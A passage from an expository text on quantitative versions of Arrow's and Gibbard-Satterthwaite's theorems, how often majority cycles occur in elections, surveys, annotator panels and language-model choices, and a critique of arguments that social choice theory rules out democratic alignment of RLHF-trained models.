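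This rule departs from always ranking R first only if every annotator prefers A to R or every annotator prefers B to R. That happens on slightly less than 2^(1−n) of profiles. If everyone prefers A to R, a cycle also requires a majority to prefer B to A. Someone who prefers A to R is likely to rank A high, so they prefer B to A with probability only 1/3, and a majority for B becomes less likely as the group grows. About 13% of the departures produce a cycle with three annotators, about 5.6% with 21, and fewer than 0.1% with 101. The paradox rate therefore shrinks much faster than the distance, and no positive constant times the distance is a lower bound on the paradox rate for every n.

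Mossel proved the first quantitative theorem that covers every rule satisfying IIA.

Mossel proved that if a rule for three alternatives satisfies IIA and its paradox rate is at most exp(−C/ε²¹), then it is within distance ε of a rule that satisfies IIA and never produces a cycle. The positive constant C is the same for every rule and every number of voters.

So if each alternative has a reasonable chance of beating every other, and the rule is not close to copying or reversing one voter's ranking, the paradox rate stays above a fixed positive number however many people vote.

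The proof has three cases, depending on which voters have influence on which pairs.

*Two influential voters.* Suppose voter 1 has influence above ε on the choice between a and b, and voter 2 has influence above ε on the choice between b and c. The combinatorial proof of Arrow's theorem needed only one profile on which both were pivotal, but a quantitative theorem needs many. Mossel (2021), in *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation*, gives a short version of the argument. With probability above ε, the other voters' choices between a and b make voter 1 pivotal, and with probability above ε, the choices between b and c by everyone except voter 2 make voter 2 pivotal.

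These events can be negatively correlated, so the probability that both happen may be lower than the ε² that independence would guarantee. For example, the first might require lopsided support for a over b and the second lopsided support for b over c, but people who prefer a to b usually don't prefer b to c. Ordinary hypercontractivity gives upper limits on how often two such events coincide. *Reverse hypercontractivity*, an inequality Borell proved in 1982, gives a lower limit, which here is ε³. Whenever both events happen, at least one of the 36 combinations of rankings for voters 1 and 2 produces a cycle, so the paradox rate is at least ε³/36.

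When no voter has influence on two pairs, Mossel uses the *invariance principle*, which extends the central limit theorem from sums of votes to more complicated functions. If no single vote matters much, replacing the votes with normally distributed variables that have the same correlations barely changes the probabilities. Dictators don't exist in this normal setting, because the functions can respond only to averages over many voters. The only way to avoid cycles is for two of the three functions to give opposite answers almost all the time, which fixes one alternative at the top or bottom. Otherwise, the paradox rate in the normal setting is at least (ε/2)¹⁸.

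When one voter has influence on several pairs, Mossel considers each of that voter's six possible rankings separately. Once that ranking is fixed, no other voter has much influence, so the previous case applies. Either cycles are reasonably common or the rule is close to one that never produces them.

The bound is extremely weak. For ε = 0.1 it is exp(−C × 10²¹). The exact theorem already guarantees a paradox rate of at least 6^(−n) for any rule that sometimes produces a cycle. If C were 1, Mossel's bound would improve on that only for groups of more than 5 × 10²⁰ voters. Mossel also proved a bound for small groups that depends on n. For a committee of 21, it guarantees a distance of at most 10% if the paradox rate is below about 4 × 10^(−15), roughly 90 times the smallest possible nonzero rate.

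### Keller's cubic bound

Mossel expected the true bound to be a fixed power of ε. In *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Keller (2018) proved that a paradox rate of at most Cε³ is enough and that this bound is tight up to logarithmic factors.

His example of a rule that comes this close to the limit ranks b first, then c, then a by default. The group always prefers b to a. It prefers b to c unless a large enough majority prefers c, and c to a unless a large enough majority prefers a. A cycle occurs only when both majorities occur together, which is unusual because someone who prefers c to b probably also prefers c to a.

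Suppose the thresholds are set so that random voting overturns each of the two defaults 1% of the time. The rule is then at distance 1% from one that always ranks b first. If the two majorities were independent, cycles would occur on 1 profile in 10,000. In a large group they occur on about 3.5 profiles in a million, not far from 0.01³, or one in a million. A neutral rule that differs from a dictatorship on 1% of votes has a paradox rate of nearly 1%.

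Keller's proof works directly when at least one pair of alternatives has an almost constant function. He writes the paradox rate as a sum of positive terms minus one other term, where each term measures how often two events coincide. Reverse hypercontractivity bounds the positive terms from below, and ordinary hypercontractivity bounds the subtracted term from above. These bounds show that the positive terms add up to more than the subtracted term.

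However, "almost constant" means within 2^(−500,000) of constant, and for rules further from constant Keller uses Mossel's theorem, which makes C far too small for practical use. A neutral rule with a 1% paradox rate is nearly dictatorial, but neither Mossel's theorem nor Keller's implies anything about a non-neutral rule with that rate.

Keller also proved a theorem with a weaker conclusion, that at least one pair has a nearly constant or nearly dictatorial function. This theorem only requires the paradox rate to be below a constant times a power of ε, where the exponent approaches 9/8 as ε gets small. The milder refusal rule is close to the worst case for this version. Its paradox rate is at most 0.471ⁿ, and Keller's theorem implies that any rule without a constant or dictatorial pair has a rate of at least about C × 0.458ⁿ. He had earlier conjectured that no rule meeting Arrow's conditions,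 other than a dictatorship, produces cycles less often than the milder refusal rule.

### More alternatives and other populations

Mossel's method for extending his theorem to k alternatives also works for Keller's. The method replaces any pair's function that is very close to a constant or to one voter's preference with that constant or preference. The theorem for three alternatives implies that the new rule never produces a cycle on any three, so it produces no cycles at all. The changes add up over k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so Keller's condition becomes a paradox rate of at most C(ε/k²)³. With ten alternatives, k⁶ is a million, so the condition is a million times stricter than Cε³.

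Mossel's theorem also holds when some rankings are more common than others, as long as each ranking has positive probability and is as common as its reverse. If the rarest ranking has probability α, the exponent 21 becomes 3 + 1/(2α²), which is 21 when α is 1/6 and 5,003 when α is 1%. According to Mossel's survey, later work removed the requirement about reversals, so the theorem holds for any distribution that gives every ranking positive probability. Keller's cubic bound still requires uniform rankings, because reverse hypercontractivity becomes too weak when the distribution is heavily skewed.

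All these versions assume that each voter's ranking is drawn independently from the same distribution. Annotators who share a culture or follow the same guidelines may satisfy this assumption if the distribution reflects what they have in common. The assumption fails if some annotators systematically differ from others or copy one another.

### When IIA holds only approximately

None of the results so far apply to the Borda count, which never produces a cycle but violates IIA. The computer scientist Noam Nisan found a short argument that no rule can always return a ranking, treat people fairly and violate IIA only on rare profiles. Mossel repeats this argument with small corrections.

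To measure violations of IIA, Nisan draws a random profile, then redraws everyone's ranking while keeping each person's preference between a and b. The measure η is the probability that the group's order of a and b changes. Under exact IIA, η is zero for every pair. For the Borda count with three alternatives and a large group, it is about 15%.

Let F be a rule that always returns a ranking, and define a second rule G as follows. For each pair, G uses only the votes on that pair and returns the order that F gives most often on profiles with those votes, so G satisfies IIA. It differs from F on a given pair with probability at most η, and on at least one pair with probability at most ηk(k − 1)/2. Since F never produces a cycle, G can produce one only on profiles where the two differ, so its paradox rate is tiny if η is small enough. The theorems of Mossel and Keller then imply that G is close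 to a rule that never produces a cycle, and F is therefore close to that rule too.

If F is the Borda count, G is pairwise majority voting. When a majority prefers a to b, the Borda count is more likely than not to agree, because the positions of the other alternatives favour a and b equally on average. In a large group, the two rules disagree on a given pair about 11% of the time. Majority voting has a paradox rate of about 8.8%, so the Borda count could not agree with it much more often. The Borda count avoids cycles only by violating IIA on a substantial share of profiles.

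*Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach* (Falik and Friedgut, 2012) also keeps the transitive outcome and weakens independence, but starts from a different condition, *independence of rankings*. This condition requires an alternative's position in the group's ranking to depend only on its position in each voter's ranking.

The Borda count fails this condition. An alternative's score depends only on its own positions, but its place in the group's ranking also depends on the other scores. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks b, c, a. Then b wins with 6 points to a's 5 and c's 1. If the first two voters swap b and c, a still has 5 points, but b falls to 4 and c rises to 3. So a moves from second place to first although it has not moved in anyone's ranking.

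Falik and Friedgut prove that with three or more alternatives, only two kinds of rule satisfy independence of rankings exactly. One always returns the same ranking. The other rearranges the positions in one voter's ranking in a fixed way, for example by putting that voter's second choice first, third choice second and first choice last. That example violates IIA. The voter prefers a to b in both the rankings a, b, c and c, a, b, but the group prefers b to a in the first case and a to b in the second.

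In the approximate version, one voter's ranking is redrawn at random. A violation occurs if an alternative keeps its position in that voter's ranking but changes position in the group's. If the probabilities of violations, summed over all voters and alternatives, total at most ε, the rule is within a distance of order k⁸ε of one of the exact exceptions.

Without IIA, the group's ranking doesn't split into separate yes-or-no functions, so Falik and Friedgut replace the ordinary Fourier expansion with the *representation theory* of the symmetric group, the collection of all ways to reorder k things. A representation assigns a matrix to each reordering so that performing one reordering after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The entries of these matrices take the place of the products of votes in the Fourier expansion. They write the number of violations as a quadratic expression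 that is zero exactly when the rule satisfies their condition. They then extend the Friedgut-Kalai-Naor theorem to rankings to show that a rule with few violations is close to an exact exception.

The theorem gives only a weak bound for the Borda count. The Borda count is far from both exceptions, so its violations, summed over voters, must be at least a constant divided by k⁸. The average per voter could therefore be as low as order 1/n. The true average is much higher, because one voter can change the order of two alternatives whenever their scores are nearly tied, which happens with probability of order 1/√n.

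The same proof covers rules with other outputs, such as a single winner, a committee of three or a president with two vice-presidents. For a single winner, independence of rankings means that whether an alternative wins depends only on the position each voter gives it.

### How often dishonest voting pays

Like Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only one bad profile, here one where a voter can gain by voting dishonestly. With 100 voters and four alternatives, a single profile has a probability of about 10^(−138).

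Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, proved that such opportunities are much more common. If a rule is at least a fixed distance from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, then a randomly chosen voter who submits a random ranking instead of their true one gains with probability at least of order 1/n. The proof derives this from a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem, a method that works only for three alternatives.

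Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, in *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2010), covered neutral rules with four or more alternatives. If the rule is at distance ε from every dictatorship, a random profile gives someone an opportunity to gain with probability at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ k³⁰)

For 100 voters, four alternatives and ε = 0.1, the bound is only about 10^(−30). It is still an advance because it falls as a power of n instead of exponentially.

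*A Quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem without Neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2014) removes the neutrality assumption for three or more alternatives. Its bound is also a polynomial in ε, 1/n and 1/k. The exceptions are rules that choose one voter's favourite from a fixed list, and rules with only two possible winners under which extra support never hurts a candidate.

They also found that randomly shuffling four adjacent alternatives in a random voter's ranking will sometimes produce a dishonest vote that benefits that voter. This weakens a proposed defence against strategic voting, which is to use a rule that makes such votes hard to compute, because someone can find some of them by trying random shuffles.

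In their proof, Mossel and Rácz treat profiles as points on a map, with a border wherever a change in one voter's ranking changes the winner. Any voter who gains by misreporting their ranking crosses a border. Mossel and Rácz show that two different voters have long borders between different pairs of winners, and in the main case they use reverse hypercontractivity to show that these borders often meet. Where the borders meet, they hold everyone else's ranking fixed and apply the exact Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to those two voters.

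Unlike the bounds on cycles, any bound on manipulation by one voter must shrink as the electorate grows. If the candidate with the most first places wins, a single voter can change the result only when the top two are within one vote of each other. With n voters voting at random, this has probability of order 1/√n. A group much larger than √n, which is 100 in an electorate of 10,000, can usually change the result, because it will usually contain enough people who prefer the runner-up to the winner but are voting for someone else, and they can switch to the runner-up.

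### Linked judgements

Similar problems arise when a group answers several related yes-or-no questions. Suppose three annotators judge whether a reply is accurate and whether it is safe, and they call it acceptable only if it is both:

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

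Each annotator is consistent, but the majority judges the reply accurate and safe but unacceptable. Kornhauser and Sager described this problem for panels of judges. List and Pettit studied rules that apply the same function to every question and found that, apart from constant functions, only *oligarchies* always give consistent answers. An oligarchy answers yes exactly when every member of some fixed set of people does, so a dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

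In 2020 Filmus, Lifshitz, Minzer and Mossel proved that a function that is almost always consistent is close to an oligarchy or a constant. Their bound doesn't depend on the number of voters, while the bound in an earlier theorem by Nehama weakened with every added voter.

*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) extended this to any fixed list of yes-or-no questions and any condition on which combinations of answers are allowed. For each question, a separate function turns the voters' answers into the group's answer. If the group's answers satisfy the condition with high enough probability, the functions are close to ones that always satisfy it. The result requires that voters answer independently and that every allowed combination have positive probability. For three alternatives, Arrow's setting is the special case in which the three answers must not all be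 equal.

The theorem must allow different functions for different questions, even when the group uses only one. Suppose the third answer must be "no" exactly when the first two are both "yes". The only single functions that always respect this condition copy one voter. Now consider a rule that answers "yes" to a question

- only if voters 1 and 2 both do, when at most 60% of all voters say "yes", and
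- if either of them does, when more than 60% say "yes".

When all allowed combinations of answers are equally common, about half the voters say "yes" to each of the first two questions and about three quarters say "yes" to the third. In a large group, the rule therefore almost always requires a "yes" from both voters on the first two questions and from either voter on the third. These answers are consistent because "the two voters did not both say yes to the first two questions" means the same as "at least one of them did not say yes to both". So the rule is almost always consistent but not close to a dictatorship.

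Alekseev and Filmus achieve this generality, but with a very weak bound. The permitted failure rate shrinks like the reciprocal of a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows as ε gets smaller.

### Classification

*Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) applies the general theorem to groups that must sort objects into categories without leaving any category empty. Suppose three reviewers must accept at least one of three applications and reject at least one. If each reviewer rejects a different application and accepts the other two, a majority accepts all three, and the "reject" category is empty.

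Filmus assumes the group classifies each object separately, using only the reviewers' labels for that object. This corresponds to IIA. There must be at least two categories and at least as many objects as categories, but not exactly two of each. The reviewers' classifications are independent and drawn from a distribution that treats the categories alike and gives every permitted classification positive probability. If the group almost never leaves a category empty, and no object nearly always gets the same label, the group almost always copies one reviewer, possibly after renaming the categories. How often the group may leave a category empty doesn't depend on the number of reviewers.

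The condition about constant decisions is necessary for the same reason as in Mossel's theorem. A group could assign each object to a category in advance, filling every category, and change an assignment only if all reviewers agree on a different one. In a large group, this rule almost never leaves a category empty, but no reviewer is close to being a dictator.

Filmus also considers groups that sort objects into clusters by deciding, for each pair, whether the two belong together. If the results are almost always coherent and no pair is kept apart almost all the time, the group's rule is close to an oligarchy, in which two objects go together only if everyone in a fixed set of people puts them together.

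The table gives the bounds for n voters and k alternatives, where ε is the distance from the nearest exception and C is a positive constant that can differ from row to row.

| Condition allowed to fail | Theorem | How often it must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive outcome, neutral rules | Kalai | at least Cε |
| Transitive outcome, k = 3 | Mossel | at least exp(−C/ε²¹) |
| Transitive outcome, any k | Keller | at least C(ε/k²)³ |
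| IIA, with rankings as output | Nisan's argument with Keller's bound | at least of order ε³/k⁸ for some pair |
| Independence of rankings | Falik and Friedgut | total over voters and alternatives at least of order ε/k⁸ |
| Honest voting is best, k = 3 | Friedgut and colleagues | at least of order 1/n for fixed ε |
| Honest voting is best, neutral rules, k ≥ 4 | *The Geometry of Manipulation* | at least ε²/(10⁴n³k³⁰) |
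| Honest voting is best, any k ≥ 3 | Mossel and Rácz | at least a polynomial in ε, 1/n and 1/k |
| Consistent yes-or-no answers | Alekseev and Filmus | at least a tower-type function of ε, whatever n is |
| No empty category | Filmus | at least a positive amount that doesn't depend on n |

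## How often group preferences form cycles

The quantitative theorems measure how often a rule fails when people rank the alternatives at random, usually with every ranking equally likely. Feys (2015), in *Fourier Analysis for Social Choice*, calls this assumption convenient but "somewhat unrealistic", mainly because it leaves out correlation between people's votes. Real groups could produce cycles far more or far less often than random rankings do. Most of the evidence on how often cycles occur is about pairwise majority voting.

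### Majority voting on random rankings

For three alternatives and a very large group, majority voting produces a cycle on about 8.8% of uniformly random profiles. Mossel traces the calculation to Georges-Théodule Guilbaud in 1952. The calculation starts from the earliest form of the paradox formula, ¼ + ¾ × (average of f(x)f(y)), with f as the majority function.

Let X be the sum of the voters' signs xᵢ for a against b, divided by √n, and let Y be the same for their signs yᵢ for b against c. By the central limit theorem, X and Y approach normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is −1/3, the average of xᵢyᵢ. The majority's decisions are the signs of X and Y, so we only need the probability that these signs agree.

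Two such variables behave like the shadows of one random point in the plane on two lines through the origin, where the cosine of the angle between the lines equals the correlation. Here the angle is arccos(−1/3), or about 109.5°. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction, so its two shadows have opposite signs with probability 109.5/180, or 0.608, and the same sign with probability 0.392. The average of f(x)f(y) is therefore 0.392 − 0.608 = −0.216, and

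probability of a paradox = 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.216 ≈ 0.088

The same approximation works for longer lists of alternatives. With four alternatives, a is the Condorcet winner if it beats b, c and d. Anyone who prefers a to b probably also prefers a to c, so a's margins over b, c and d have pairwise correlation +1/3, and all three are positive with probability 0.206. Each alternative has the same chance of winning, so a Condorcet winner exists 82.5% of the time.

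| Alternatives | No Condorcet winner (large group, random rankings) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 36.9% |
| 10 | 48.9% |

The chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of alternatives, k, grows. It shrinks roughly like 1/√k for three voters and 1/k^(2/3) for five, and the rate approaches 1/k as odd-sized groups get larger (results reviewed in Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*).

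Cycles are more common than these figures suggest, because with four or more alternatives there can be a cycle among the alternatives that a Condorcet winner beats. For example, d may beat a, b and c, while a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

### When rankings have something in common

If voters choose their rankings uniformly at random, chance alone decides the majority on each pair, however many people vote. Even a slight shared preference can make cycles much rarer. Suppose 5% of a population always rank a, b, c and everyone else ranks at random. The population then favors a over b, b over c, and a over c by only 52.5% to 47.5%, but in a random sample of 10,001 voters the chance of a cycle drops from 8.8% to less than one in a million. In general, if a population's own majorities contain no cycles or ties, a large enough random sample almost never produces a cycle.

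Uniform rankings are therefore close to a worst case for large groups, but a population divided equally among Condorcet's three rankings is worse, because a large sample from it almost always produces a cycle. When Liu and colleagues chose the shares of the six rankings at random, only about 6% of the populations had cyclic majorities.

Majority cycles can't occur when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed in an order where each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose five annotators have such preferences about the length of a reply, and the choices are 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. Two like 50 words best, and the other three like 100, 200 and 400 words best. The median favourite is 100 words. It beats 50 words because three annotators have a favourite of 100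 or more, and it beats both longer replies because three have a favourite of 100 or less. If we remove the 100-word reply, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so the new median favourite beats everything left. Repeating this ranks all the replies by majority preference, and the argument works for any number of alternatives.

An annotator who prefers both a very short answer and a full treatment to anything in between breaks the pattern. A few such people can cause a cycle only if the majorities are narrow. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, where b is the reply of middle length. Anyone who prefers c to a and a to b ranks b last. If 53% of people prefer c to a and 54% prefer a to b, at least 7% must hold both preferences. If only 5% rank b last, those two majorities can exceed 50% by at most five percentage points in total.

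Preferences about length may well be close to single-peaked. But replies that differ in length, tone and religious outlook at once have no obvious order along a line, so the single-peakedness argument does not rule out cycles among them.

### Elections and surveys

In real elections, a Condorcet winner almost always exists. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked ranked ballots from three countries and polls from a free online voting service.

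| Votes | Number | Average number of candidates | Average number of voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 9 (polls with a winner) | 33 (polls with a winner) | 26.4% |

Only 16 of the 1,936 elections (0.8%) lacked a Condorcet winner. With random rankings, the figure would be about 25% for five candidates and 37% for seven. A much larger share of the internet polls lacked a Condorcet winner, but most of those polls were small, and the published figure doesn't separate cycles from ties, which can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner.

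Both American exceptions were cycles that depended on a close result. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below her, Arab would have beaten everyone. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

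Annotation projects rarely have thousands of voters per prompt, so small panels are a better comparison. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) drew random panels of five people from existing preference surveys, along with four random items per panel, and checked whether each panel's majority preferences formed a cycle. They found cycles in 10.7% of panels for types of sushi and 14.6% for films, compared with 21.1% for random rankings. The film rankings came from ratings on a five-point scale, and breaking ties between those ratings may have added some cycles.

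Panels of five therefore produce cycles at roughly half to two thirds of the random rate, even on subjects where tastes partly agree. Five people are too few for a modest shared leaning to outweigh chance, so the contrast with elections doesn't show that people have less coherent preferences about sushi than about councillors.

### A theorem that makes cycles almost certain

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are a basic obstacle to training language models with rewards, because no set of rewards can reproduce cyclic majorities. They prove that under a standard model of how people rank responses, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

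The model is named after Luce, whose condition on choice probabilities came up in the discussion of IIA. Each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each later one in the same way from those that remain. If the weights are equal, all rankings are equally likely.

Suppose all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, and a fixed number of annotators, at least three, rank k responses independently. Then

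probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂k)

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights, but not on k.

For an odd number of annotators, we can see why by dividing the k responses into separate groups of three. In Luce's model, the rankings within different groups are independent, and each group has at least some fixed chance p of containing a cycle. So the chance that no group contains a cycle is at most (1 − p)^(k/3), which shrinks exponentially as k grows. With three annotators and equal weights, p is 1/18, so 99 responses contain a cycle with probability at least 84%. The true probability is much higher, because this bound considers only 33 of the 156,849 possible groups of three.

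The theorem depends on keeping the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows. In Luce's model, the share of the whole population that prefers response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward ln λᵢ. So the population's majorities never form a cycle, and a reward function represents them perfectly. When the weights are unequal, cycles appear only because too few people were asked.

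For example, suppose one response, the favourite, has weight 10 and 1,000 rivals each have weight 1. About 91% of the population prefers the favourite to any given rival. In a sample of three annotators, there is a 2.3% chance that at least two prefer a given rival, so on average about 23 of the 1,000 rivals beat the favourite. With 101 annotators, the chance that even one rival beats it is practically zero.

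The theorem is a good reason to be cautious about small panels. But Luce's model assumes a population whose preferences fit a reward function, so the theorem does not show that people's preferences are too cyclic for one. The model also leaves out Condorcet's case, in which a population contains several groups with firm and conflicting rankings, so we can't use it to estimate how often that case occurs.

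Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses to a prompt, and the preferences of any small panel of annotators probably form a cycle somewhere among them. But a cycle matters less if it involves responses the model would hardly ever give.

### Cycles in annotators' judgments

The best published counts of majority cycles in preferences over AI outputs are for images. Zhu and colleagues asked two panels of five professional designers to compare images from four image generators, using 80 prompts for each of nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Majority preferences formed a cycle on 84 of the 720 prompts, or about 12%, and the rate for individual criteria ranged from 6% to 15%. Random rankings would produce cycles 21.1% of the time. On an older dataset of photo-style images, panels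 of five produced cycles 6% of the time.

The low rates don't support their conclusion that there are no factions with incompatible tastes. If a panel contains only two factions, each with its own fixed ranking, the majority's ranking is always that of the larger faction, so no cycle can occur, however deeply the factions disagree. Condorcet's paradox needs at least three different rankings.

For text, there appears to be no published count of majority cycles in either CoVal or PRISM. CoVal would be well suited to one. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) used a version with 1,399 profiles, each with four responses and about 17 annotators on average. They tested how training methods respond when one annotator changes a ranking or drops out, but their main results don't include a cycle rate.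 *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) built 319 elections from CoVal to study which responses people find acceptable. If CoVal's annotators had ranked at random, roughly one profile in six would lack a Condorcet winner, and an actual count could be compared with that rate. PRISM can't be used for this comparison, because only one person judged each prompt.

Automated judges produce cycles too. *Close and Sort* (2026) used ten judges from JuStRank, a benchmark of AI models that evaluate other models. It sorted AI systems into groups of seven with similar ability and built 400 profiles for each group. In the six strongest groups, between 29.5% and about 40% of profiles were cyclic. These rates don't show that automated judges are less coherent than designers, because seven closely matched systems offer many more opportunities for a cycle than four images do.

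### Disagreement, sparse labels and noise

A dataset can contain a cycle even when the population's majority preferences don't. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies a, b, c and the other 40% rank them c, b, a, so the majority prefers a to b to c. If three annotators each rank all three replies, at least two of them share a ranking, so the majorities can't form a cycle. But many projects send each pair to different people. With three new annotators for every pair, each recorded majority has a 35% chance of disagreeing with the population's, and the three recorded majorities form a cycle 23% of the time. If coin flips decided each pair, they would form a cycle 25% of the time. With 101 new annotators per pair, the chance of a cycle falls to about 2%.

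Collecting complete rankings from the same people removes this problem, though a small panel may still misrepresent the population. A cycle caused by a small sample tends to disappear as annotators are added. Asking the same people again reveals careless answers. A cycle that survives all three checks is good evidence of real disagreement, but none of the studies behind the counts above made all three. Zhu and colleagues found no cycles within any single designer's comparisons, so their cycles came from combining designers, but they had only five designers, and a larger panel might not have produced the same cycles.

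A single language model's choices can also form a cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of 50 items, repeating each question with different wordings and with the items in both orders. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car. In these dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

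Most earlier work treated such results as noise around a single ranking. If that were right, and a model chose A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than noise of that kind could explain in nearly every test, and controlling for wording and order didn't remove the effect. (Breaking the rule doesn't require a cycle. Choosing A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60%, is enough.)

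Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which treats each answer as coming from one of several consistent rankings picked at random. This often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. Combining these rankings can produce cycles for the same reason that combining voters' rankings can. The effective number of rankings ranged from one to almost five, although in tests on artificial data the method became less reliable at five.

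In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit needed only one ranking, so a mixture can't be the whole explanation. Several rankings also don't always represent several sets of values. For example, the fit for OLMo 3 7B used almost five rankings of cities by population, even though that task has a correct answer.

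## The argument that Arrow's theorem rules out democratic alignment

If people disagree about how a chatbot should behave, one could let them vote on it. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that no such vote can succeed. He gives two arguments, and the one based on Arrow's theorem runs roughly as follows:

1. When several annotators disagree, RLHF combines their preferences into one collective preference.
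2. A democratic way of combining them must meet Arrow's conditions. It must accept whatever rankings people have, return a transitive ranking, respect unanimity, satisfy IIA and have no dictator.
3. With three or more possible responses, no rule meets all of these conditions.
4. So no voting rule can democratically align one model with everyone.

Premise 3 is Arrow's theorem. Premise 1 is true when annotators want different things, though not when some of them are simply mistaken. Most of the dispute is about premise 2.

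The conclusion also goes further than the premises. They imply that every rule breaks at least one condition on some profile, but we can't infer from that how well the resulting model serves anyone. Mishra grants that every vote leaves some people unhappy and says his point is that there is no *unique* voting rule. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that either. It shows that no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions. Many rules meet the remaining conditions if IIA is dropped, and only the Borda count meets Maskin's conditions.

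Mishra's example shows that reasonable voting rules can disagree. Of the annotators, 30% rank three responses 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 2 wins under plurality voting because it has the most first-place votes. Instant-runoff voting eliminates response 3, and response 1 then beats response 2 by 55% to 45%. (Mishra attributes each win to the other rule.) Majorities also prefer response 2 to response 3 and response 3 to response 1, so the pairwise majorities form a cycle.

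### Sen's theorem on individual liberty

Mishra's second argument uses a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. It is about rules that must choose at least one alternative on every profile, and it uses two conditions:

- *Pareto*: the group never chooses an alternative if everyone prefers some other one.
- *Minimal liberalism*: at least two people each have a pair of alternatives that is theirs to decide, so the group never chooses the one they like less.

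Sen proved that no rule with an unrestricted domain meets both. In his standard example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

| | First | Second | Third |
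|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would rather have nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his to make, so Prude reading it is ruled out. Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, and that choice is his, so nobody reading it is ruled out. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle rules out Lewd reading it, which was the only option left.

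The same thing happens when the two pairs have no alternative in common. Suppose one person decides between x and y and another between z and w. If the first ranks the alternatives w, x, y, z from best to worst and the second ranks them y, z, w, x, then the Pareto condition excludes x and z, and the two people's rights exclude y and w.

Mishra adapts the example to three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. The rankings he gives create no conflict between individual rights and Pareto. Both annotators prefer the neutral statement to "fascist", and the second prefers "not fascist" to the neutral statement, so "not fascist" wins without violating either. A conflict would arise if the second annotator ranked "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and the neutral statement last, but that ranking hardly fits the defender of the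 party whom Mishra describes.

He concludes from Sen's theorem that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem shows only that conflict arises on some profiles, namely those where people care about each other's private affairs. If one user wants blunt replies, another wants gentle ones, and neither minds what the other receives, a model can give each user what they want without violating either condition.

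If the model must instead give everyone the same reply, the choice isn't private to anyone. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) similarly argues that Sen's liberalism is sensible for matters like the color of one's wallpaper, but would give at least two individuals dictatorial power over parts of state surveillance policy. No annotator has a right to that kind of power over a shared model's default answer.

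Some people care what chatbots tell others, for instance about religion or sex, so Sen's conflict could occur in practice. A developer who lets users decide for themselves would then sometimes have to violate Pareto. In the example, that means letting Lewd read the book although both men would prefer that Prude read it. Violating Pareto may be acceptable here, since the men's agreement rests partly on each one's wishes about what the other reads. Sen's theorem uses neither IIA nor transitivity, so objections to those conditions don't affect this argument.

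### Earlier and later versions

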